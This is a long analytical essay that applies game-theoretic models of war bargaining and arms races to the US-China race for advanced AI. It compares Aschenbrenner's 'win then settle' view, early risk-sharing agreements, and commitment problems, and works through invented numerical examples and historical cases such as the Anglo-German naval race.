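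The two bargaining ranges don't overlap. A fast rival won't accept less than 0.45, and the leader would rather race a slow rival than give it more than 0.25. In Fearon and Jin's model, a gap like this prolongs wars. Their ratio m is (0.25 − 0.083)/(0.45 − 0.083) in this case, or about 0.45.

### Why the opening offer has to rise

Suppose the leader thinks the rival is equally likely to be slow or fast. It can make one offer, and if the rival refuses, they race to the end. An offer of 0.083 is just enough for a slow rival, and leaves the leader with 0.917. A fast rival refuses, and the leader then expects 0.45 from the race. On average the low offer earns the leader

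0.5 × 0.917 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.683

A safe offer of 0.45, which either type would accept, leaves the leader with 0.55. The low offer is therefore better for the leader, even though it has a 50% chance of leading to a race that both sides would have given something up to avoid. The leader would prefer the safe offer only if it put the chance that the rival was slow below about 21%.

The calculation changes if the leader can make another offer after a refusal. If only a fast rival would refuse 0.083, the leader will conclude from a refusal that the rival is fast. It will then want to offer 0.45 and keep 0.55, because racing a fast rival is worth only 0.45 to it. A slow rival can foresee this. If it refuses the first offer and passes for fast, it races for one half-year and then collects the better offer, unless somebody has a breakthrough first. It can expect

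−0.01 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.45 = 0.406

To get a slow rival to accept at the start, the leader has to raise its opening offer from 0.083 to 0.406, almost five times as much.

With that offer, screening gains the leader very little. The leader keeps 0.594 if the rival is slow. If the rival is fast, they race for half a year before settling, which is worth −0.01 + 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.53 to the leader. The average is 0.562, compared with 0.55 from the safe offer. Nearly all the benefit of the low offer came from the leader's ability to make it final.

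A slow rival would accept less if it had to wait longer for the offer of 0.45. It would take 0.367 if the wait were two half-years and 0.303 if it were four. It would settle for less than 0.25, the most the leader would knowingly give it, only if it expected to wait at least seven half-years. If the leader could improve its offer after a month, the slow rival would accept no less than about 0.44.

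The leader might do better by not negotiating. If it races to the end, it can expect 0.75 against a slow rival and 0.45 against a fast one, an average of 0.60, which is more than it gets by opening at 0.406 or by making the safe offer. An offer of 0.406 gives a slow rival too much. If the rival accepted, the leader would learn that it had offered too much and would want to go back to racing, so a slow rival might not trust the deal.

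These calculations compare a few possible plans but don't fully solve the game. In a full solution, each side's plan would be its best response to the other's at every stage.

### What a half-year without a breakthrough means

In Powell's war, an opponent that survives another round looks stronger. In the invented race, a round without a result has the opposite meaning. Nobody succeeds in 88% of half-years if the rival is slow, but in only 80% if it is fast. Each half-year without a breakthrough therefore multiplies the odds that the rival is slow by

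0.88 / 0.80 = 1.1

If the leader initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be slow or fast, it will put the chance of a slow rival at 59% after four such half-years and 68% after eight.

Strength shortens this race because a strong rival is likely to finish soon, whereas in the earlier war examples it prolongs the war because a strong side is hard to beat. Some wars might also work like the race. Fearon and Jin describe a case in which a strong rebel group could quickly take over the state, while a weak one could only sustain a longer war with little hope of winning. They see nothing odd about this case but leave it out of their analysis, so their results on how bargaining unfolds don't necessarily apply to the race.

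The reversal also depends on the assumption that a fast rival doesn't slow the leader down. Suppose a fast rival could hire away the leader's researchers and cut its chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 2%. The race would then have a 12% chance of ending in each half-year whichever type the leader faced, and the leader would learn nothing about its rival's type from a half-year without a breakthrough. If a fast rival could cut the leader's chance below 2%, surviving another round would make the rival look stronger, as in Powell's war.

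The reversal can make a settlement harder to reach as the race goes on. Suppose the leader initially puts the chance that the rival is slow at 30%. Racing to the end is then worth 0.54 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.55 it keeps by making the safe offer. But if talks start a year late and nobody has had a breakthrough, the leader's estimate rises to 34%. Racing to the end is now worth 0.552, so the leader no longer wants to make the safe offer.

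A refused offer still suggests that the rival is fast, just as it suggests strength in Powell's war. In the race, a round without a breakthrough suggests that the rival is slow, so the two signals can cancel out. If a fast rival always refuses an offer and a slow one refuses it ten times in eleven, a refusal followed by a half-year without a breakthrough leaves the leader exactly as uncertain as before.

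The leader could learn more about its rival if racing cost more. At a cost of 0.01 per half-year, even a slow rival expects a small gain from racing to the end, so both types stay in. At 0.03, a slow rival would expect a net loss from racing, while a fast one could still expect 0.35. Only a fast rival would then stay in, unless a slow one hoped for a better offer. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies a related winner-take-all race, in which each firm has private information about how soon an invention is likely to arrive and sees only whether the other firm has quit. In such a race, a firm may take its rival's persistence as a sign that the rival has had encouraging results.

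A lack of breakthroughs may also mean that a breakthrough is impossible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models two firms that start out equally unsure whether the first stage of a project can succeed at all, and that can learn this only by trying. In an AI race, suppose the leader knows that its rival is slow but sees a 20% chance that nobody can ever achieve a decisive breakthrough. After four half-years without one, it should raise that estimate to 29%. It would then expect to gain less from racing, although each half-year would cost as much as before.

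The invented race also leaves out progress short of a decisive breakthrough, whereas real developers release new models regularly. Suppose a fast rival has a 50% chance of matching the leader's newest model in any half-year, and a slow rival has a 25% chance. If the rival matches it in a given half-year, the odds that the rival is fast double. That more than offsets the drop in those odds from seven half-years without a breakthrough.

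## First view: race until the lead is clear, then settle

Some people think the leader in an AI race should keep going until everyone can see who will win, and only then offer the loser terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win." China would then know it couldn't win and would have no better option than to negotiate. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human). In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the most dangerous systems.

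Aschenbrenner called the hope for an earlier safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also realize it might never recover from falling a few months behind, so it would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead. He contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that neither could gain much by cheating. He also thought a long lead would make the race safer. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months on safety at the most dangerous stage, but with a two-month lead it would have no time to spare.

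Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how much a lead could matter. The American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar, an "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, while offering a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would become isolated, until they too were better off taking the bargain and giving up the race.

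Both writers had a nuclear precedent in mind. The United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology and asked them not to build bombs. This worked better with smaller countries than with its main rival, the Soviet Union. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its own weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968, when the Soviet Union was strong enough to help write it.

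Both essays describe the race as it looked in 2024. Brakel soon replied to Aschenbrenner in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) that cooperating with China would serve American interests much better than an adversarial strategy. Aschenbrenner went on to found an AI investment fund. The estimated American lead is about six months, well short of the two years he hoped for.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wanted to deny China advanced chips, partly to give democracies time to build AI more carefully. But his central demand, according to The Decoder, was that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In September 2026 he moved further from the original plan by calling for pacing, which would have developers slow down before anyone has won.

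### How far this follows the principle of convergence

The argument broadly matches Slantchev's principle of convergence. The results of the race bring the rivals' estimates together, and the loser then accepts terms it would have refused earlier. The loser must be able to see that it is behind, which depends on how much AI developers reveal.

However, Aschenbrenner's condition for a deal is much stricter than Slantchev's, which requires only that the rivals agree on the odds. In Aschenbrenner's account, the leader waits until its victory is nearly certain.

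The time between a clear lead and outright victory may also be short. In the war over four objectives described earlier, A has a fairly clear lead once it wins the first battle. But it then needs only one more victory and has a 60% chance of getting it in the next battle, so it might win the war before the two sides agree on terms. Aschenbrenner accepted that a lead of months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly, in which case the rivals would have only months to negotiate.

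Offers also play a smaller role in this view than in the models. Aschenbrenner's leader makes no offer until the end, so it has to judge its rival from the race alone, without learning from refusals. Amodei's coalition makes its offer early and leaves it open. The offer can stay the same, rather than rise as in Powell's model, because the rival's prospects without a deal keep getting worse.

### Whether wars end when one side is clearly losing

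Most wars are fairly short. Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, found that when leaders go to war expecting an easy victory, they usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few deaths, which helps the two sides negotiate an agreement. This fits the first view well, but it doesn't explain the few wars that are far longer and more destructive.

Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, tested the theory with data on individual battles, whereas earlier studies had used whole wars or years of war. He used US Army data on 379 twentieth-century battles, which he grouped by opponents into 35 pairs. For each battle, he recorded whether the war between that pair ended with that battle. He used the number of days the two sides had spent in battle to measure how much they could have learned.

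Ramsay compared two accounts of what fighting reveals. In one, battles gradually correct mistaken estimates of who would win a long war, so the chance of peace should rise as fighting continues. In the other, which he calls screening, some states are bluffing about their willingness to fight. The chance of peace should then rise at first, as the bluffers give up, and fall once only determined opponents are left.

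The results fit screening better. The chance that a battle would be the last rose over the first 30 or 40 days of combat and then fell. After 250 to 300 days, a war was less likely to end than it had been after the first battle. The chance rose again only in the very longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. Fearon and Jin's model produces a similar pattern, with most settlements near the beginning or the end.

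Wars that are easy to settle drop out of the data early, so the later part of the curve covers wars that are harder to settle. The decline therefore doesn't show that another month of fighting makes a particular war harder to settle. The pattern held when Ramsay left out the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars, but became less certain when he allowed for fixed differences between wars and decades (p = 0.11). The data also leave out naval battles and mostly cover wars involving Western powers or Israel.

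Some of Ramsay's other results are harder to reconcile with waiting for a clear lead. Wars were especially likely to end when the two sides had equal national resources. They were less likely to end when the imbalance was slight, and the likelihood rose again only when it was severe. Ramsay suggested that evenly matched opponents have little hope of long-term success, while a small advantage encourages the stronger side to continue without making the weaker side desperate. An American lead of a few months might have the same effect, if a lead in AI works like an advantage in military resources.

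Wars were also more likely to end when the state that started them had lost more battles than it had won, and less likely to end when that state was ahead. The first result supports the idea that a losing challenger will give up. But the second suggests that a winning state often prefers to keep fighting, whereas Aschenbrenner's leader is supposed to stop and offer a deal.

Ramsay found little sign that dramatic or one-sided results end wars. A large gap between the two sides' casualty rates slightly raised the estimated chance of peace (p = 0.25), and a very surprising battle raised it from about 8% to 25%, but neither effect was statistically significant. If AI races are similar, a single impressive model may not persuade a rival that it has lost.

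Weisiger's later article, *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), also supports the first view. It uses the timing of each country's battle deaths in every interstate war in Correlates of War, a standard historical dataset. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more willing to make concessions when their battlefield results had been getting worse. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely.

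This seems to contradict Ramsay's finding that peace becomes less likely through most of a long war. The two studies measure fighting differently, one by deaths and the other by days in battle, and Weisiger's data cover many wars that are missing from the Army's. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. In both studies, though, a brief shock does little to end a war.

Weisiger also found that a change of leader sometimes leads a country to reconsider a war, especially if it is an autocracy. New leaders with no political ties to those in power when the war began were more likely to take office when it was going badly, and more likely to end it. The first view assumes that the rival government will accept the evidence that it is losing, but in some wars this happened only after the leaders who had chosen to fight left office.

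Eric Min has collected the most detailed evidence on negotiation. Min (2020), in *Talking While Fighting*, recorded which days of every interstate war since 1816 included talks, and the book *Words of War* (2025) combines this record with data on 1,708 battles. About 83% of war-days had no talks. Min thinks one reason is that an offer to talk can look like weakness. When Fidel Castro privately proposed negotiations to President Johnson in 1964, he added that Johnson should not take the message as a sign of weakness. A leader in AI development that waits until its advantage is obvious has less reason to fear looking weak, which is a point in favor of Aschenbrenner's timing.

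Min measured how one-sided recent fighting had been by the difference in the number of battles each side had won over the previous 60 days. The table shows what happened when this difference grew by one.

| | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of war-days with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Share of talks that outsiders brought about | 23% | 67% |
| Change in the rate at which talks begin, per extra victory | +15% | No clear effect |
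| Change in the rate at which talks lead to settlement, per extra victory | +27% | +122% |

Before 1945, each extra victory in a side's advantage over the previous two months raised the rate at which talks led to a settlement by about 27%, so a three-battle advantage would roughly double it. The effect after 1945 looks larger, but the estimate is very rough, and the true increase per extra victory could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 316%. Min attributes the other changes to the international institutions created after the Second World War, which push governments into talks whether or not the fighting has given them a reason to agree.

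This is probably the best evidence for the first view, because talks succeeded more often when one side had been winning. But the effect came from recent victories. The balance of victories over the whole war had no clear effect on when talks began or whether they succeeded, although before 1945 it made outright military victory more likely. A leader in AI might therefore have a large and stable advantage without getting any closer to a deal. Min's measure is fairly crude, since it gives every battle the same weight, however decisive.

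A rival that agrees to negotiate may also have no intention of settling. Of the 189 periods of talks in Min's data, 137 broke down and 52 ended the war. Talks that the two sides began themselves multiplied the odds of a war ending by about 12, while talks that outsiders brought about multiplied them by about three. Some governments negotiate to improve their position for the next round of fighting. A country that had fallen behind in AI could similarly use negotiations to gain time.

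### When one side can't afford to keep up

An AI race is more like an arms race than a war, because the rivals compete by building things. Andrew Kydd modeled arms races in *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000). In his model, if two states knew how long each could afford to keep building, they could skip the race and agree on terms that reflected its likely result. They race because they don't know, and the race shows which of them can't keep up.

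An invented example shows how a state might learn whether its rival is rich or poor. Suppose A thinks the two are equally likely. A rich rival matches A's building in 95% of years, while a poor one does so in 60%, by borrowing or cutting other spending. Each year in which the rival keeps up multiplies the odds that it is rich by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. After three such years, A puts the probability of a rich rival at 80%.

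If the rival instead falls behind in the first year, the odds that it is rich fall to an eighth of what they were (0.05/0.40), and A's estimate drops from 50% to 11%. The rival would have to keep up for between four and five years to cancel out that one failure. A rival that is running out of money therefore has a strong reason to hide the first sign of it.

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War began with this kind of uncertainty. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who built up the German fleet, wrote in his memoirs that the British at first considered Germany's budget too small for a first-class navy (Tirpitz 1920, in *England and the German Fleet*). Tirpitz had reason to present himself as having proved them wrong, but Germany did build much faster than the British expected. From 1908 to 1911 it began building four large warships a year. Britain responded in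 1909 by ordering eight at once, and its government proposed new taxes to help pay for them.

Germany could not keep this up while also paying for a large army, and after 1911 it started building only two or three large ships a year. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, thinks Britain's superior finances decided the race almost at once. If so, Germany went on competing for years after it had effectively lost. When war began in 1914, Britain had 49 battleships and Germany had 29, according to Military Wiki.

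So far this fits Kydd's model, but the two countries never reached a settlement. In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss one. Germany was willing to make naval concessions if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later asked only for a promise that would not apply if Germany was the aggressor. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane mission, describes how Britain still refused. Germany therefore got nothing for admitting it had lost the race. In Military Wiki's account, the British saw nothing to gain from a treaty because their naval superiority was already secure.

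A race between two British broadcasters ended differently. Rupert Murdoch's Sky began satellite broadcasts to British homes in February 1989, and British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB) followed in spring 1990. They sold incompatible equipment and bid against each other for Hollywood films. By that autumn, Sky was losing roughly £2 million a week and BSB considerably more. BSB was in the weaker position, but Murdoch's company was heavily in debt and might not have been able to continue for long either.

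The two firms announced a merger in November 1990. Each side's shareholders received half of the new company, BSkyB, although Sky's managers took charge and BSB's own satellite service later closed. Both firms had learned from their losses what it would cost to continue, as a costly-process model would predict. But Sky agreed to an equal split while it was still in danger itself, rather than waiting until it was certain to win. The merger also gave both groups of owners a stake in the same business, which rival states can't easily arrange.

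### What a certain winner would offer

Britain's refusal in 1912 points to the main weakness of the first view. A leader that is sure of winning has little reason to offer much. Suppose the leader in an AI race has a 95% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and finishing the race would cost each side 0.02. Racing is then worth 0.93 to the leader and 0.03 to the rival, so both would accept only a deal that gives the rival between 0.03 and 0.07. If the two had settled when the leader's chance was only 60%, the rival would have received between 0.38 and 0.42.

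Waiting leaves the bargaining range just as wide, but nearly all of the prize then goes to the leader. Aschenbrenner's proposed terms, which guarantee noninterference and share the benefits of superintelligence, sound better for China than that. If the United States were about to win anyway, it would need some reason to offer them.

One possible reason is that the prize might be enormous. If it were worth 50 times the rival's present economy, a 5% share would be worth two and a half times that economy. The leader might also lose very little by sharing medical advances or cheap energy. Such a deal works best if the rival mainly wants to be richer. A government that cares most about its independence could become much wealthier and still feel that it had lost.

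Aschenbrenner's own answer was that a losing rival can still do damage. He wanted to avoid a standoff in which China made a last attempt to sabotage Western AI projects. How much this threat would improve the offer depends on what the rival could gain from sabotage. If sabotage could only hurt the leader, reducing its payoff by an average of 0.15, the leader would be willing to give up as much as 0.22 of the prize. But the rival's own prospects would be no better, so it would still accept 0.03 if the leader could make that a final offer.

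Sabotage that put the rival back in the race would give it a stronger claim. Suppose it had a 30% chance of destroying enough of the leader's data centers to make the contest even again, when racing would be worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 to each side. The rival could then expect

0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.165

and the leader could expect 0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.795. The rival's share would now have to be between 0.165 and 0.205, so even the smallest acceptable offer would be more than five times as large as before.

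This answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument. He expected that superintelligence would probably let its owner find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, before the rival could use them. That country would have much less to fear from sabotage or retaliation, and so less reason to make a generous offer. A settlement would therefore require China to accept that it was losing while it could still do serious harm, and the United States to offer good terms before that danger had passed.

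## Second view: settle before anyone knows who will win

Once a leader is certain to win, it has little reason to share the prize. Supporters of an early settlement therefore argue that rivals should agree on how to divide it while each might still lose. Each would give up its chance of taking everything in return for protection against getting nothing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for early collaboration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary, Bostrom wanted developers to start collaborating while nobody knew who would benefit most, but thought this would be hard because few people yet saw the project as important. For the time being, he proposed only a "common good principle" that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals.

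Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* restated the case in March 2026, suggesting that the United States and China might agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. By late 2026 both governments regard the AI race as decisive, so a lack of interest is no longer the main obstacle to such an agreement. The United States leads by an estimated six months, which may leave the result open.

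### Uncertainty that both sides share

This argument relies on uncertainty that both sides share. In an AI race, neither side may know whether a new training method will work at a much larger scale, or whether any AI system could give its owner a decisive advantage. The test results of an unreleased model, by contrast, are private information.

Shared uncertainty doesn't by itself make rivals fight. In Slantchev's model of a war of many battles, two sides, A and B, settle at once if both know the odds. A can work out what B would get by refusing an offer, fighting one battle and then making its own best offer, so A offers that much and B accepts.

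This result depends on what the two sides want. In an earlier model by Smith, states sometimes preferred to fight even when they knew the odds. Slantchev attributes the difference to Smith's assumption that states value a good military position for its own sake, not only for the settlement it brings. AI firms might resemble Smith's states if they profit from each new model while the race continues.

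In Slantchev's model, the two sides don't mind risk, and settling early saves them the costs of fighting. If they were averse to risk, settling early would also spare them the risk of losing, but only if they settled before they knew who would win.

### How news can destroy a deal

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that accurate public information can leave people worse off if it arrives before they have had a chance to trade, a result now known as the Hirshleifer effect.

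This example uses numbers from Forethought. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and 25 in a dry year, while a neighbor on lower ground will harvest 25 in a wet year and 100 in a dry one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree to pool their harvests and split them equally, each is sure of 62.5 sacks.

Suppose also that each farmer values grain by its square root, so that extra sacks matter less to someone who already has many. Without the agreement, a farmer's harvest is worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 on average, the same as a guaranteed 56.25 sacks. Pooling is therefore worth 6.25 sacks to each of them. But if a perfect forecast arrives before they sign, the farmer who will have the good harvest will refuse. Before the forecast, each would have given as much as 6.25 sacks to keep it secret.

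A forecast that arrives after the farmers sign does no such harm, and may even help them choose better crops. Hirshleifer accepted that when people can change what they produce, this benefit has to be weighed against the lost insurance. In an AI race, the tests that show who is ahead might also show that a system is dangerous. Rivals that avoided them to protect a future deal could miss the warning, so it would be safer to sign first and then test.

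### Dividing a prize of 100

Suppose A and B are racing for a winner-take-all prize of 100. Each side values a share at its square root, and racing uses no resources. At even odds, the race is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each side, the same as a guaranteed share of 25. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 25 and 75 to racing.

If A's chance of winning rises to 90%, racing is worth 9 to A and 1 to B. A now demands at least 81 and B at least 1, so A's share must be between 81 and 99. Once A is certain to win, it demands all 100 and there is no bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning, the width of the range is

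100 − 100p² − 100(1 − p)² = 200p(1 − p)

This bargaining range disappears when the result is certain, because it comes only from the wish to avoid risk and not, as in Fearon's formula, from the costs of fighting. If racing were also costly, a narrow range would remain even then.

Forethought assumes a stronger dislike of risk. In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser keeps one, and each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable. The table gives the shares that A could receive under each assumption.

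| A's chance of winning | A's share if value is the square root | A's share in Forethought's example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 1% to 99% |
| 90% | 81% to 99% | 40% to almost 100% |
| 95% | 90% to almost 100% | 63% to almost 100% |
| 99% | 98% to almost 100% | 91% to almost 100% |
| 100% | No range | No range |

In Forethought's example, both sides would accept an equal split as long as A's chance of winning was between about 8% and 92%. If each side's utility were instead the square root of its share, both would accept an equal split only if A's chance was between about 29% and 71%.

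Two risk-averse sides have reason to settle now rather than wait for news, even if they are sure to settle afterward. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year both sides will learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. If they settle today, each can have 50. If they wait and settle in the middle of the new range, one will get 90 and the other 10. A risk-averse side that doesn't know which it will get might value that prospect only as much as a certain 40.

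Even a side that is already behind does better by settling now than by waiting for its luck to change. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning today, and news will either raise this to 100% or lower it to 60%, with equal probability. Settling today in the middle of the range gives B 20. If B waits, it gets either nothing or 40, and it values that gamble only as much as a certain 10. A loses slightly as well, since waiting reduces the value of its deal from 80 to about 79.

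Forethought makes the same argument more generally. If both sides expected the odds to move in A's favor, they would already have raised their estimate of A's chance, so today's odds are their best guess of tomorrow's. News can still move the odds either way, but on average it reduces the total gain from a deal. In Forethought's example, the leading side may have a reason to hold out, but the trailing side can then offer it better terms now and still do better than by waiting.

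### Whether governments want insurance

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, defend the assumption that people dislike this kind of risk. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance", which describes people choosing rules for society without knowing their own place in it. Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, when or where, so most people would benefit from a scheme that redistributed some of the gains. They think this applies to power as well as wealth, since most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

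The veil of ignorance is thinner for the United States and China because they know a good deal about their present positions. Forethought therefore calls it partial, but still expects earlier deals to depend less on bargaining power and more on what benefits everyone.

Governments may not value power as individuals do. A government that valued half the prize at much less than half the value of the whole would rather gamble than split it. For example, if each side valued a share in proportion to the square of its size, each would demand about 71% of the prize at even odds, and they could not agree. The wish for insurance may also weaken as technology improves. *Superintelligence 28* mentions that people may want more resources if they can use them to live longer.

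In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) doubt that it makes sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares. They cite Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". If both governments believed this and wanted that position badly enough, they would have little interest in insurance.

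### When only one side knows the odds

An early deal is much harder to reach if the uncertainty isn't shared. Suppose B knows whether it is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A doesn't know and thinks the two are equally likely, so it again puts its own chance of winning at 50%.

If A offers an equal split, a weak B will accept and a strong B will refuse, because racing is worth 64 to a strong B. As in the invented race, A would regret its offer if B accepted, because A would have an 80% chance of beating a weak B and would rather race than take 50. To be sure of a deal, A would have to offer B 64, even though a weak B needs only 4.

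So although the odds look even to A in both examples, the equal split works only when they also look even to B. Two governments may share much of their uncertainty about how AI will develop, but each also knows things about its own laboratories that the other doesn't. Racing for longer can reveal this private information, as in the first view, but the same results may also determine who will win.

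Different starting beliefs can block a deal even if neither side is hiding anything, as in Smith and Stam's model. If A and B each put their own chance of winning the prize of 100 at 70%, each demands 49, and they can agree because the demands total 98. If each puts it at 80%, each demands 64, and they have to race because the demands total 128. Risk aversion can therefore make up for only a little overconfidence.

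Hirshleifer compared this with a horse race. Suppose a race costs $100 to stage, and finding the fastest horse is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets won't pay for the race alone, but several owners who each believe their own horse is fastest may split the cost. Together they would spend $100 to learn something worth $5. Rivals in AI might likewise reject a good early deal because each is confident of winning.

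### What learning who is ahead does to safety

Information also affects how carefully rivals race. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state's existing resources determine its capability, and it chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level. A state that chooses 0.7 has a 70% chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins, but lowers its performance by 0.7. A disaster is equally bad for both states.

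A's chance of winning is

P = e^(m × k(A)) / [e^(m × k(A)) + e^(m × k(B))]

where k(A) and k(B) are the two states' performance levels. The number m measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If A's performance is 0.2 higher than B's, its chance is 55% when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20.

If capabilities are public, the race is most dangerous when the two states are close. Suppose the better performer always wins, a victory without disaster is worth 1, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 0.1. If the two states' capabilities differ by only 0.09, the weaker one can overtake by cutting safety slightly. The leader has to cut its safety until its rival would gain nothing by overtaking, which leaves the leader with a safety level of 0.1 and the race with a 90% chance of ending in disaster.

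With a gap of 0.45, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. With a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe, because the weaker state could overtake it only by being so careless that it would do no better than by losing.

If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state can be careful because it is probably ahead, while a weak state cuts safety because it fears it is behind. The danger is greatest when both are weak, since neither knows that the other is weak too.

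Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is usually safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, the two were equally risky when m, the measure of decisiveness, was about 6, and secrecy was safer above that level. Below it, luck matters enough that close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. A state that can't see its rival's capability responds less because it has to allow for many possible gaps.

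They also considered a race in which neither state knows even its own capability. Such a race is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own capability, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead is less willing to take risks. A real government would rarely know so little about its own capability, but the result fits the second view's claim that ignorance can be useful.

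The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built missiles of its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have prevented the buildup, though Soviet leaders had an obvious reason to hide their weakness.

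The space race shows how close rivals can react when they see each other's progress. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite program as urgent, but gave it priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. These examples show how the model might apply, but they don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

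A race may also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long it would take to build one. If AI follows the same pattern, rivals could share information about their capabilities more safely now than in the final stages. A publicly known lead of a few months would be especially dangerous late in a decisive race.

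The risk grows further if the losing state's system can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but has less control over whether a disaster happens. If neither state knows its own capability and losing is again worth 0.1, making the two systems equally important to safety can cut each state's safety level by 45%. A race in which both systems are dangerous seems to describe AI better than one in which only the winner's is, because several developers already use powerful systems while the race continues.

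The states in this model can't negotiate, so its results are about safety, not the chance of a settlement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines agreements between firms to share very large profits from AI. Firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous, because sharing the profits gives them less reason to cut safety. When capabilities are public, firms would often join a wider range of agreements late than early, which is evidence against always settling as early as possible. Rivals that discover they are close may lose some of the benefit of insurance, but they also learn that racing is more dangerous.

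### Keeping the deal after the odds change

The main objection to the second view is that an early deal may not last once the sides learn who is ahead. Forethought accepts that a side confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong reason to break its promise. Damage to its reputation or the threat of sanctions might not deter it if it could soon dominate the countries that would punish it.

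Suppose A and B split the prize of 100 equally while the odds are even. If A later has a 70% chance of winning, racing is worth 49 to A, so A still prefers its share of 50. At 75%, racing is worth about 56, and A would rather break the deal. With the stronger dislike of risk in Forethought's example, A would keep an equal split until its chance exceeded about 92%. The deal can therefore hold without outside enforcement if the odds shift somewhat, but not if the sides learn that one of them is almost certain to win.

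If both sides expect to renegotiate whenever the odds change, they lose most of the benefit of signing early. In the earlier example, where within a year one side will have a 90% chance of winning, an equal split that they can't enforce is worth no more than waiting, because each side still expects to end up with either 90 or 10.

A shorter or more limited agreement would reduce the harm from a mistake. Forethought points out that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a country that expected an AI agreement to expire soon might race to be stronger when the next negotiations began. A permanent agreement would remove that reason to race, but governments would have to divide something whose value they don't yet understand.

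## Third view: the obstacle is trust in promises, not lack of information

Some theorists see the risk of a broken promise as the main obstacle to any settlement, early or late. On their view, two rivals could know everything about each other and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal once power has shifted.

Before a preventive war, both states would prefer a guarantee that the rising state won't exploit its future strength. But as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains, both know the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant.

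### When power shifts too fast

Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Suppose that A is strong but declining, B is rising, and they have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner keeps both prizes. A has a 70% chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 0.2. To A, fighting is worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2

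B can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 1.2 and 1.6 over the two years.

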